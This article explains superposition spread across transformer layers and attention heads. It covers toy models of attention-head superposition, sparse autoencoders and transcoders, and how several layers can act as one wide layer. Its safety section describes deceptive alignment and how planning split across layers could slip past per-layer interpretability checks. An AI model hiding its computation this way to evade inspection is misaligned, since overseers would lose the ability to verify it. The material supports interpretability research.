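# Superposition spread across layers and attention heads

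## What it means for a computation to be spread over layers or heads

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each containing many neurons and attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these parts compute, usually by studying one neuron, one attention head or one layer at a time. Superposition across layers and superposition across attention heads are the hypotheses that a transformer can divide one computation among several layers or heads, each of which also contributes to other computations. If so, studying any one part alone would not reveal the whole computation.

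### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and at the end the model converts the result into a score for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

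Each layer only adds to the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the stream after a given layer as the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP layers so far. This means layer 20 can read layer 3's output directly, unless a layer in between has cancelled it by writing its negative. But the stream is crowded, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

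The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each token position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get one number per neuron, passes each number through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to write the result back. Since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, single neurons are a natural place to look for meaning. The residual stream has no such natural axes, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior.

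Attention heads move information between positions. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Each head has a QK circuit, which compares the current position with earlier ones and sets how much weight each gets, and an OV circuit, which sets what the head copies from them. For example, in a one-layer model, a head at the word "in" can look back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind", completing "keep … in mind". "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) predicts that patterns stored in the same head will interfere with each other. A head that stores both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the score of "keep … in bay", because where it looks and what it copies are separate factors. The paper reports many such errors in the weights of small models.

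### Features and superposition

A feature is a property the network represents about its input or computation, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept more of them and let their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

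*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a smaller case, with three directions of length 1 placed 120 degrees apart in a plane, so the overlap (the inner product) between any two is −1/2. A feature is read by projecting the vector onto that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

- If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three projections are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU removes the negative values and leaves 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right.
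- If the first two are active, the projections are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The readout finds the right pair but at half strength.
- If all three are active equally, the directions cancel and the vector is zero. No method of any kind can then tell "all present" from "none present".

These errors are the interference that superposition causes. Some of it is unavoidable, because for *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs must add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. Here that minimum is 1.5, and the triangle reaches it exactly (six ordered pairs at 1/4 each), so no other arrangement of three directions has a lower total. Superposition is still worthwhile when features are rare. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about one in a hundred of the inputs where any feature is active.

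Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes two neurons each respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues accordingly still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

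Storing features is also different from computing them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the term "representational superposition" for when a network packs features it has already computed into the residual stream for later use. In computational superposition, a bank of neurons computes more features than it has neurons, so the average neuron must help compute many. The question of whether layers or heads share work is mainly about computational superposition.

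### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate overlapping features. It takes the activation vector at one place in the model and computes a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the strength of one candidate feature, which has its own direction. Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the results should give back the original vector. The collection of directions is called the dictionary.

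Training balances accurate reconstruction against using few features. The usual loss, as Barez and colleagues give it, is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a constant times the sum of the feature strengths. Raising the constant reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction worse. If the constant is too small, the reconstruction is good but uses so many features that it explains little. Researchers mostly report L0, the average number of features active at once. Training penalizes the sum of the strengths instead because the count changes only in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. Neither L0 nor the error means much alone, so a fair comparison holds one fixed. For example, Shi and colleagues report that, at many of the places tested, a design called the gated SAE needs about half the L0 of the original design for equal fidelity.

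A good score still doesn't guarantee the right features. In an experiment that the same survey reviews, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, built artificial activations from them, and trained dictionaries of exactly the right size. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. The result depends heavily on the design, since another one, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same kind of setting.

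A transcoder has the same form but a harder task, because it must predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe a step of computation and not just the contents of a vector. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods in a model built so that every MLP output is a sparse sum of known vectors. SAEs, which are given the output they have to rebuild, matched those vectors only moderately, with a similarity between 0.365 and 0.469 (1 is a perfect match), and transcoders did better. Results on ordinary language models are mixed. One team found transcoders level with SAEs or ahead on GPT-2 small and two other small models, but another found them behind at six layers of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

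Both tools, in their basic form, cover a single layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders. It notes that cross-layer transcoders, whose features help predict the outputs of several MLP layers, are generally sparser at a given error but take more compute to train and run. Crosscoders, from October 2024, apply the same idea to activations, with one dictionary for many layers.

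### Two conditions

A computation is in superposition across components when several components each do part of it and each of those components also does part of other computations.

Suppose a unit in layer 5 is active on recipes and contracts, and a unit in layer 6 is active on recipes and obituaries. If both are active, the text is a recipe. If only the first is active, it's a contract, and if only the second is, it's an obituary. A later layer can separate the three with very little arithmetic. Let *a* and *b* be the two activations, each 0 or 1. Then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) equals 1 only for a recipe, ReLU(*a* − *b*) only for a contract, and ReLU(*b* − *a*) only for an obituary. Someone who inspects only layer 5 can't tell whether its unit is responding to a recipe or a contract. The scheme fails when a contract and an obituary occur together, because both units are then active, as they are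 for a recipe. As with the three directions in the plane, the failure matters little if it is rare.

Superposition is spread across layers only when several layers share a computation and each of those layers also serves other computations. If the layers did nothing else, an investigator could group them and read the computation from the group. If a single layer carried out many computations, each entirely within that layer, this would be ordinary superposition, and an SAE on that layer could in principle separate them.

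Published usage is not always this strict. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe how a circuit could be spread over layers. Because the residual stream is a sum, two successive layers are "almost parallel branches", apart from the one path by which the earlier can influence the later. A circuit that needs only one step could therefore have half its parts in each layer. They think this might happen naturally in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses "cross-layer superposition" for a few features that are active at several layers and together encode one concept, which covers only the first condition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, speak of features "spread across heads" and treat spreading across layers as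 a separate question. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* comes closer to the second condition in describing heads that together implement more patterns than one would naively think possible.

The second condition is also the easiest to assume without evidence. One commenter on the Alignment Forum post *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* made this point about an earlier toy model. An algorithm that doesn't line up with individual heads may not be packing in extra circuits, and the investigator may simply have failed to understand it. Theory also hasn't yet established how much could be packed in, because the known limits on superposition apply to one layer of a given width, and Shi and colleagues found no published limit for features that several layers hold jointly.

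### Four things that look similar

**Persistence.** If layer 3 writes "this text is in French" into the residual stream and the next seventeen layers don't change it, an SAE at each of these layers will find the same feature. The feature then appears to be spread over all of them, although only layer 3 computed it. Lindsey and colleagues sketch a case in which two features combine into a third partway through a run of five layers. Separate SAEs would list 13 features where three are enough.

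**Amplification.** Layer 8 detects that the subject of a sentence is plural, and layer 9 reads that result and writes more of the same. The feature grows over two layers, just as it would if they had computed it jointly. Lindsey and colleagues give this as an alternative explanation for the gradual growth they observed in many features, and say that circuit analysis would be the best way to decide between the two. One such test would be to delete what layer 8 wrote. Layer 9 would still write its part of the feature if it computed that part itself, but not if it only amplified layer 8's result.

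A computation is redundant when several components each perform all of it. For example, three heads might each copy the same name from earlier in the text, when any one of them would be enough. Inspecting one head then reveals the whole computation. Redundancy mostly complicates experiments that remove components, since deleting a head that matters may change nothing. It can also be hard to see in the weights. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Elhage et al., 2021) notes that a head may give a token no weight only because another head already handles it.

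**Multi-step circuits.** A model that has read "A B C … A B" predicts C by using heads in two layers. A head in the earlier layer records which token came before each position, and an induction head in the later layer uses that record to find what followed B last time. In small attention-only models, induction heads appear only when there are at least two attention layers. The computation is spread over layers, but each head completes a different step, and the intermediate result is in the residual stream between them, where an investigator can read it.

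A trained model can combine these patterns. Two layers might jointly compute a feature that a third amplifies and ten more pass on unchanged. A dictionary feature that is active across many layers is therefore weak evidence that the layers compute it together until someone rules out persistence and amplification.

### Why this matters for safety

Developers mostly judge a model's safety by its behavior. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioral methods, such as training on human feedback and adversarial testing, are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. One response is to build models whose internals people can read. The hope is that if every layer had to keep its contents in a clear form, hidden planning or search would have to show up somewhere as readable features for candidate actions, their predicted results,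 and a choice among them.

Most ways of enforcing this act on each layer separately, for example by limiting how many neurons may be active at once. Such a limit reduces what one layer can do. Because training still rewards accuracy, it favors ways around the limit. A 2024 argument that two layers can act as one wide layer suggests that a model could get around the limit by sharing work across layers.

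Constraining individual layers has failed to eliminate superposition before. The softmax linear unit (SoLU), introduced in 2022, is an activation function that makes the neurons of an MLP layer compete, so that a strongly active neuron suppresses the rest. It increased the number of neurons that represent a single concept, but the suppressed neurons kept small activations with many features packed into them, and the normalization step that followed could scale these back up. Barez and colleagues conclude that local constraints may not remove the incentive toward superposition, and see this as a reason to try constraints on the whole network, such as setting most of its weights to zero. The features in SoLU were packed into small activations within a layer, so this result is not evidence that features spread across layers.

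A layer-by-layer check can miss a single step that is divided among several layers. For example, if several layers each do part of a comparison between two possible actions, each part could look like a small contribution to some ordinary task, and an inspector could approve every layer without ever seeing the comparison. Using many layers does not by itself cause this problem. If a plan passes through a dozen layers and each one does a complete step, there are a dozen intermediate results for an inspector to find.

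## 2023 to early 2024: toy models in which attention heads share circuits

Researchers first tested whether attention heads might share circuits by studying toy models, which are networks small enough for a person to work out everything they compute. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published three short notes on the subject between May 2023 and January 2024, and asked readers to treat them like preliminary results shown at a lab meeting. By July 2023, its researchers doubted that the May model was an example of superposition at all, and in January they presented a different model that was a better example. Two groups elsewhere built on the May model, and one of their authors also came to doubt that it showed superposition.

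### Skip-trigrams that one head cannot learn

A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C", or [A]…[B] → [C] for short. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. They chose skip-trigrams that begin with the same token but end differently, such as [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5], and called these "OV-incoherent".

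A single head can't learn both of these rules. At both [1] and [2], the head attends to [0], and its OV circuit turns that token into changes to the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. The changes are the same in both places because the OV circuit receives only the token the head attends to, not the one it attends from. The head could raise the logits of both [4] and [5], but then each would get a probability of at most one half in both places. The "keep … in bay" error described earlier has the same cause.

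Dividing the head's attention between several tokens doesn't help. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if it puts weight *a* on [0], its output is *a* times what it copies from [0], plus (1 − *a*) times what it would have written if [0] had been absent. When [0] is absent there is nothing to predict, so that second part must not favor either [4] or [5]. Any preference between them has to come from what the head copies from [0], which is the same at [1] as at [2].

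A head can handle one such rule by attending to [0] only from [1]. If each head worked this way, a layer would need one head per rule. The team gave its models more rules than heads, and the models still learned them, with each skip-trigram spread over at least two heads. The team concluded that the heads were holding the rules in superposition, and warned that studying one head alone could give a misleading picture of a circuit stored this way. They could not yet say what the heads were doing. Their diagrams of which head attended to what were easy to follow for a few skip-trigrams but soon became unreadable as they added more.

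### The two-head algorithm

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported working out the algorithm by studying a simpler model with two heads. Two heads are enough for a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams, with no errors.

Head 0 always attends to the current token, and raises the logit of whatever would come next if [0] had appeared earlier. At [1] it raises [4], and at [2] it raises [5]. Head 1 attends to [0] if there is one, and writes nothing when it does. If there is no [0], head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output. Taking 10 as the size of the change to the logits, the possible cases are:

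| Earlier text | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains [0] | [1] | +10 to [4] | 0 | +10 to [4] |
| contains [0] | [2] | +10 to [5] | 0 | +10 to [5] |
| no [0] | [1] | +10 to [4] | −10 to [4] | 0 |
| no [0] | [2] | +10 to [5] | −10 to [5] | 0 |

With twelve possible tokens and all other logits at zero, a total of +10 gives the right token a probability of 99.95%. A total of zero gives every token the same probability, which is correct for random data.

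The algorithm works because both heads can attend to the current token. An OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the token its head attends from, but when a head attends to its own position, that token is also the one it attends to. Head 1 supplies the condition. When [0] is present, Head 1 attends to it and therefore attends less to the current token, which switches off the cancellation. Adding a third rule, [0]…[3] → [6], requires one more entry in each head's OV circuit but no additional heads.

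This undermined the argument from May, which relied on the model having more skip-trigrams than heads. If the whole set of rules is one computation with two parts, two heads can implement it without superposition. The team wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least if features are directions in activation space. They added that trained models don't divide the work as neatly as the table does; each head handles some of the skip-trigrams instead.

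The toy models needed two heads partly because their embeddings were trivial, so the current token could affect the logits of other tokens only through a head. In an ordinary transformer the embeddings are trained, and the direct path from the current token to the output could raise the logit of [4] after every [1]. Head 0 would then be unnecessary, and head 1 could do the rest.

The warning about studying one head alone is better supported than the label. Someone who examined only head 0 would conclude that the model always predicts [4] after [1], which is wrong whenever [0] is absent.

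Other small models have since shown the same pattern of one head adding and another subtracting. Softmax, the function that produces attention weights, can't output negative values, so a computation that needs negative weights requires a second head. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes small transformers in which one head can therefore do only part of the required computation, while two heads can do all of it by acting as a positive and a negative component.

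Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models on a simplified version of indirect object identification, a task in which a model that reads "When John and Mary … John gave … to" should predict "Mary". Six names and a fixed template allowed only 60 possible sequences. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads was always right. One head wrote roughly the sum of the correct and wrong names' directions, *c* + *w*, and the other wrote roughly their difference, *c* − *w*. These add up to 2*c*, so the wrong name cancels out. Neither head shows the rule by itself, but this is a division of labor rather than superposition because the two heads have no other task.

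Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, which performed about as well but worked differently. To test whether the second head depended on the first, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input used to compute the second head's attention pattern. Accuracy fell by about 100%, so the two layers were working in sequence rather than in parallel.

### Two tokens at once

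Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe replied to Anthropic in August 2023 with *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*. They agreed that the July algorithm looked more like building a complex feature out of simple ones than like superposition. They thought real superposition might arise in a different task, where the head always attends from the same token but the right answer depends on two earlier tokens together.

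Their sequences end in 0 and contain exactly two "signal" tokens from 1 to 4, among others that don't matter. Each unordered pair of signal tokens has its own correct answer, and a token may be paired with itself, which makes ten pairs. In the model they describe, each of the two heads attends to only one signal token at a time. Head 0 attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 follows the reverse order of priority, which is 1, 4, 3, 2.

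If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3, which rules out a 2, and raises the answers for the pairs (3,3), (3,4) and (3,1). Head 1 attends to 4, which rules out a 1, and raises the answers for (4,4), (3,4) and (4,2). Only (3,4) gets a contribution from both heads. The opposite rankings make this work for all ten pairs, including repeated tokens. With two 3s, head 0 raises (3,3), (3,4) and (3,1), and head 1 raises (3,3) and (3,2), so (3,3) is the only pair that both heads raise.

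A commenter on the post objected that one head could do all of this by attending equally to both signal tokens. Each signal token would add 3 to the score for the pair in which it is repeated, and 2 to the score for every other pair it belongs to. If the signal tokens are 3 and 4, the pair (3,4) gets 2 + 2 = 4, while (3,3) and (4,4) get 3 each and every other pair gets 2 or less. If both are 3, (3,3) gets 6 and the next-highest pairs get 4. The head needs only enough internal dimensions to distinguish four tokens. Greenspan and Wynroe had themselves found that a single head could solve the task if it had at least four dimensions, and each head in their example had five. In the commenter's view, the model had spread less than one head's worth of work over two heads, rather than squeezing several features into each.

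One of the post's authors later accepted most of this, and agreed that interference between heads, or a representation spread over them, doesn't amount to superposition. The author still pointed out that two heads with only one dimension each also solved the task perfectly, where the commenter's simple method isn't available, and that training produced the opposite rankings even when the heads had room for the simple method. A model can therefore spread a computation over heads without needing to, so spreading is poor evidence that the model had too few heads.

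The commenter made the general point in a 2024 essay, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. As with the rotated features described earlier, neurons can look mixed without any superposition. For example, a small network that multiplies two numbers, *x* and *y*, can learn to approximate the two squares in *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4 and subtract one from the other. Its neurons then respond to mixtures of *x* and *y*, which could puzzle an investigator who varied one input at a time, even though the network has only two quantities to represent.

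### Gated attention blocks

In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Chris Mathwin and colleagues tried to undo the sharing. They trained a replacement attention layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the output of a toy model's original layer. Each head had an extra gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of positions, which multiplied the head's attention from one position to the other.

A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair of positions. It is based on the sum of the gate values, each raised to the power 0.6, so sharing across heads incurs a larger penalty than concentrating in one. Two half-open gates add up to about 1.32, compared with 1 for one fully open gate. An ordinary sum would be 1 in both cases and so would not favor either arrangement.

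In their main example, a model with four heads had learned five skip-trigrams that all began with [0]. For each of four skip-trigrams, one head could produce the right answer alone, while the fifth, [0]…[4] → [9], depended on all four heads. After training, the replacement layer had a separate head for each of the five. The right answer still ranked first after removing any combination of the other heads. The method also worked on the two smaller trained models they report and on models whose weights they set by hand.

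This test checks only whether a head can produce the right answer when the skip-trigram is present, not whether it also avoids raising [9] when [0] is missing. A head that raised [9] after every [4] would pass, as long as other heads cancelled it when [0] was missing. The second head in the July algorithm did exactly this. Mathwin and colleagues did not study in detail whether the replacement worked the same way internally as the original. They also made no thorough comparison with an ordinary layer that had more heads, which matters because sharing has little benefit in a layer with as many heads as skip-trigrams.

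The penalty applies when two heads attend from one position to the same earlier position, so it may also have no effect on Greenspan and Wynroe's model, whose heads usually attend to different tokens. A commenter described another case it would miss. Suppose there are three heads and three tasks, and each task requires copying more information than one head can carry. Heads 1 and 2 could do task A, heads 2 and 3 task B, and heads 3 and 1 task C. This meets both conditions for superposition, since every task uses two heads and every head serves two tasks. With six heads, each task could have its own pair, but both heads in a pair would still need to attend to the same place. The penalty would be the same, so it would not push training toward separating the tasks.

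The same commenter pointed out that the penalty compares heads only within a layer. If a two-layer model had more skip-trigrams to learn than pairs of heads within each layer could handle, it could pair heads from different layers, and the penalty would not detect this. The reply conceded the point. Nobody had shown a model doing this, but the argument is an early version of the worry that any constraint applied to each layer separately can miss sharing across layers.

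### Five operations in two heads

In January 2024 Jermyn, Olah and Conerly returned to the question with a model that had more operations than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes five "true" attention operations, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit, which were random and sparse (most entries were zero). The correct output was the sum of the five operations' outputs, followed by a ReLU. The model had to imitate this with two heads. It received the five attention patterns for each example. It learned how much of each pattern to put into each head, and used the same proportions to combine the five OV circuits.

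The algebra is close to that of the earlier toy models of features. Let *A*ᵢ be the attention pattern of operation *i*, *W*ᵢ its OV circuit and *X* the residual stream. The correct output is ReLU(Σᵢ *A*ᵢ*XW*ᵢ). Let **m**ᵢ be the pair of numbers that gives operation *i*'s share in each of the two heads. Multiplying out the model's two heads gives

ReLU(Σᵢ Σⱼ (**m**ᵢ · **m**ⱼ) *A*ᵢ*XW*ⱼ).

The terms with *i* = *j* are the five operations the model should perform. The others are errors, in which the model attends where operation *i* attends but copies what operation *j* copies. Their size depends on the overlap between **m**ᵢ and **m**ⱼ. The model could avoid them all and keep every operation at full strength only if the five directions were at right angles to each other, but a plane holds at most two such directions. By the earlier formula for minimum overlap, the squared overlaps must add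 up to at least 5 × (5 − 2)/2 = 7.5. The model can either make these errors or drop operations.

The team plotted the five pairs of numbers as points in a plane. The arrangement strongly reminded them of *Toy Models of Superposition*, where features often settled into regular geometric shapes. This model is a much clearer case of superposition than the one from May. It has five operations by construction, so their number is not in dispute, and at least one of the two heads must serve several of them if the model keeps all five.

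Superposition depended on the OV circuits being sparse. When the team made them dense, they mostly stopped seeing signs of it. The algebra suggests that this is because each error term in a sparse OV circuit changes only a few of the output numbers, and the ReLU removes the error where it makes an otherwise inactive output negative. A dense circuit spreads every error over the whole output, where it interferes with what the other operations write.

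The model is given the attention patterns, so it leaves out a large part of what attention heads do, which is computing where to attend. It can also combine patterns with negative coefficients, and a real head could not reproduce the result because its attention weights can't be negative. The experiment shows that sharing is useful under the right conditions if heads can be mixed freely, but it doesn't show that a transformer's QK circuits could produce the mixture.

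Later work with ordinary softmax attention suggests that heads can share without this freedom. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies models that see a few input–output examples and predict the output for a new input, for several regression tasks at once. With at least two heads per task, training gave each task its own pair. With fewer than two per task but more than two in total, such as three heads for two tasks, some heads worked on more than one task. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers weaker evidence from a small transformer. In that model, heads that copy a token from earlier in the text never put more than about 80% of their attention on the correct one, on average, and the way they interact hints that they may be in superposition, a suggestion the paper calls somewhat speculative.

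A toy model can show that training finds a shared solution under stated conditions, and it provides a case with a known answer for testing methods of separating heads. These results don't establish how common sharing is in language models. Whether language models meet the same conditions depends on how many attention operations they need and how sparse their OV circuits are, both of which the designer of a toy model chooses. Language models also have MLP layers, trained embeddings and many layers of attention, any of which might do work that a toy model has to divide among its heads.

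In early 2024 the evidence from language models was still indirect. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how these models recall facts, points to groups of heads that seem to do the same job, such as the several induction heads often found in one model. These heads could equally be redundant, and the study leaves finding a real example of attention head superposition to future work. Jermyn and colleagues later used the January model's way of combining attention patterns in a tool for trained models. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the January model as a direct demonstration of such superposition, though in a constructed case.

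All three of Anthropic's toy models had a single attention layer, so they could not show whether layers share computation. The January update's list of open problems for outside researchers included building a toy language model that exhibits cross-layer superposition.

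## 2024: why readable layers can still hide a shared computation

Anthropic's January 2024 update, which presented the five-operation attention model, also contains a note on MLP layers by Brian Chen and Chris Olah. They trained small models with a penalty that keeps most neurons inactive, hoping that each neuron would then have a single meaning. The activations became sparse, but some neurons still had several meanings. Later that year, researchers elsewhere described more general ways that several layers could carry out one step together, so that no single layer would show the whole step.

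### Sparse neurons that still have several meanings

In one of the one-layer models, Chen and Olah found a neuron that was active very rarely and responded mainly to three unrelated things: "'s" after "it", "/" after "and", and "of" after "many" or "some". No other active neuron could distinguish them, but the model still made reasonable predictions in all three cases.

It could do this because the MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, which already contains the current token. As a made-up example, suppose the neuron adds 5 to the logits of "not", "or" and "them", and the stream adds 5 to the logit of every word that often follows the current token. After "it's", "not" gets 5 from each source, or 10 in total. "House" gets 5 from the stream only, because it often follows "'s", while "or" and "them" get 5 from the neuron only, because they rarely follow "'s". In this example, it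 takes both the neuron and the stream to single out "not".

The note describes such neurons as "in superposition with the residual stream" and suggests that this may be a case of a more general problem, "cross-layer superposition". The model had only one layer, so the neuron shared the computation with the token embedding and the attention heads, not with another MLP layer. In a deeper model, the residual stream would also contain the output of every earlier MLP layer.

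The residual stream can't be made sparse in the same way, because it has no natural axes and therefore no units like neurons whose activity a penalty could limit. Chen and Olah concluded that superposition inside an MLP layer is better than superposition between the layer and the stream, and that a method that replaces the first with the second makes things worse.

They then trained a model in which the MLP layer's output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. This severely limited the model's performance. Only one neuron was active on any given input, but neurons still had several meanings. One neuron was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy". When it was weakly active, the model predicted words such as "was", "had" and "said", and when it was strongly active, the model predicted "acy".

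The final softmax makes this possible. Suppose a neuron's activation *x* is 1 for feature A, 2 for feature B and 3 for feature C, and only one of them occurs at a time. Chen and Olah propose the logits *x*, 3*x* − 3 and 5*x* − 8, which give:

| *x* | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, −3 | 72%, 27%, 1% |
| 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| 3 | 3, 6, 7 | 1%, 27%, 72% |

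The right feature has the highest logit each time. Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes the right answer almost certain.

In principle, this method lets one neuron encode any number of features, as long as no two occur together. If feature number *k* has the logit 2*kx* − *k*², which equals *x*² − (*x* − *k*)², the feature whose number is nearest to *x* always has the highest logit, because *x*² is the same for every feature. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to such a neuron because they treat the strength of an activation as the amount of a feature, whereas here different strengths mean different features. Chen and Olah expected this kind of code to be harder to work with than ordinary superposition.

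They reported one neuron from each model and did not estimate how common such neurons were. The second model also had an extreme constraint that no practical language model has.

An earlier counterexample had led Anthropic to give less priority to training for sparse activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) explain that they had expected models without superposition to perform worse but be very useful for research. They even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings.

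The explanation uses four equally common features, A, B, C and D. They never occur together, and each has its own correct next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model always gets A right. Otherwise it has to guess among three tokens, which costs ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

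Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. An on–off neuron conveys the most information when it is on half the time, whether or not the features that turn it on are related.

The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, both arrangements have an average loss of exactly 1/2. In the first, the model predicts 1/3 for each of three tokens on three-quarters of the inputs, which gives a squared error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, and the error on the remaining quarter is zero. In the second, the squared error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 on every input. Language models train on cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make all of a language model's neurons readable. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, which avoids this problem.

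This counterexample involves a shortage of neurons and no sharing between layers, but it helps explain how sharing could arise. If sparsity leaves a neuron ambiguous, the model can reduce its loss further by getting the missing information from somewhere else, as it did from the residual stream in Chen and Olah's first model.

### Two layers as one wide layer

An MLP layer computes *f*(*x*) = *B* ReLU(*Ax* + *b*), where *A* and *b* set what each neuron reads and *B* sets what it writes. Leaving out attention and normalization, two layers in a row turn the residual stream *x* into

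*x* + *f*₁(*x*) + *f*₂(*x* + *f*₁(*x*)).

The layers would be side by side if it weren't for the *f*₁(*x*) inside *f*₂. Because of it, the second layer's neurons receive *A*₂*x* + *A*₂*f*₁(*x*) + *b*₂. But if the second layer reads only from directions in which the first never writes, *A*₂*f*₁(*x*) is zero, and the result is

*x* + *B*₁ ReLU(*A*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *B*₂ ReLU(*A*₂*x* + *b*₂).

This is a single wide layer with all the neurons of both layers. Its input matrix is *A*₁ stacked on top of *A*₂, and its output matrix is *B*₁ placed beside *B*₂. Since ReLU acts on each neuron separately, it doesn't matter which layer a neuron is in. By the same argument, 16 layers of 1,000 neurons can act as one layer of 16,000.

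Several narrower layers can therefore jointly compute anything that one wide layer can compute in superposition, as long as none of them uses another's output. Someone who examined one of the narrower layers would see an arbitrary selection of the wide layer's neurons.

This independence requires the layers to keep some directions of the stream free or tolerate small errors. MLP layers typically have more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the first layer could write in every direction, leaving the second no direction to read without interference. Normalization also limits independence, because it rescales the stream according to its overall size before each layer reads it. The first layer can therefore slightly affect the second even by writing in a direction the second doesn't read.

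Trained models come fairly close to this independence. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) ran neighboring layers of Meta's 32-layer Llama 2 7B in pairs, so that neither layer in a pair received the other's output. Pairing all the layers from 4 to 29, without retraining, raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token, so lower is better) from 6.2 to 9.1. Randomly shuffling layers 15 to 25 also raised it to 9.1.

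The model still worked, so many neighboring layers must depend on each other only weakly. But the rise in perplexity corresponds to a substantial increase of about 0.38 in the loss per token, so the second layer in a pair does use some of the first layer's output. Calvo González and colleagues interpret the shuffling result as several layers working at the same level of abstraction. We would expect this whether layers shared computations or each did a separate job that its neighbors didn't need.

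### Scattering a pairwise-AND network over many layers

A network that computes logical ANDs shows what such sharing could look like. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers *m* features, each either present (1) or absent (0), with only a few present at once. The network has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, with ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) for features *a* and *b*, so a million features would need about 500 billion neurons.

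The method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both.

For example, suppose 20 neurons are connected to both "French" and "legal", and one of them is also connected to "recipe". On a French legal text, all 20 neurons output 1, so the average is 1. On a French recipe, only the neuron connected to "recipe" is active, so the average is 0.05. That neuron has the same output for both texts, but the average easily distinguishes them.

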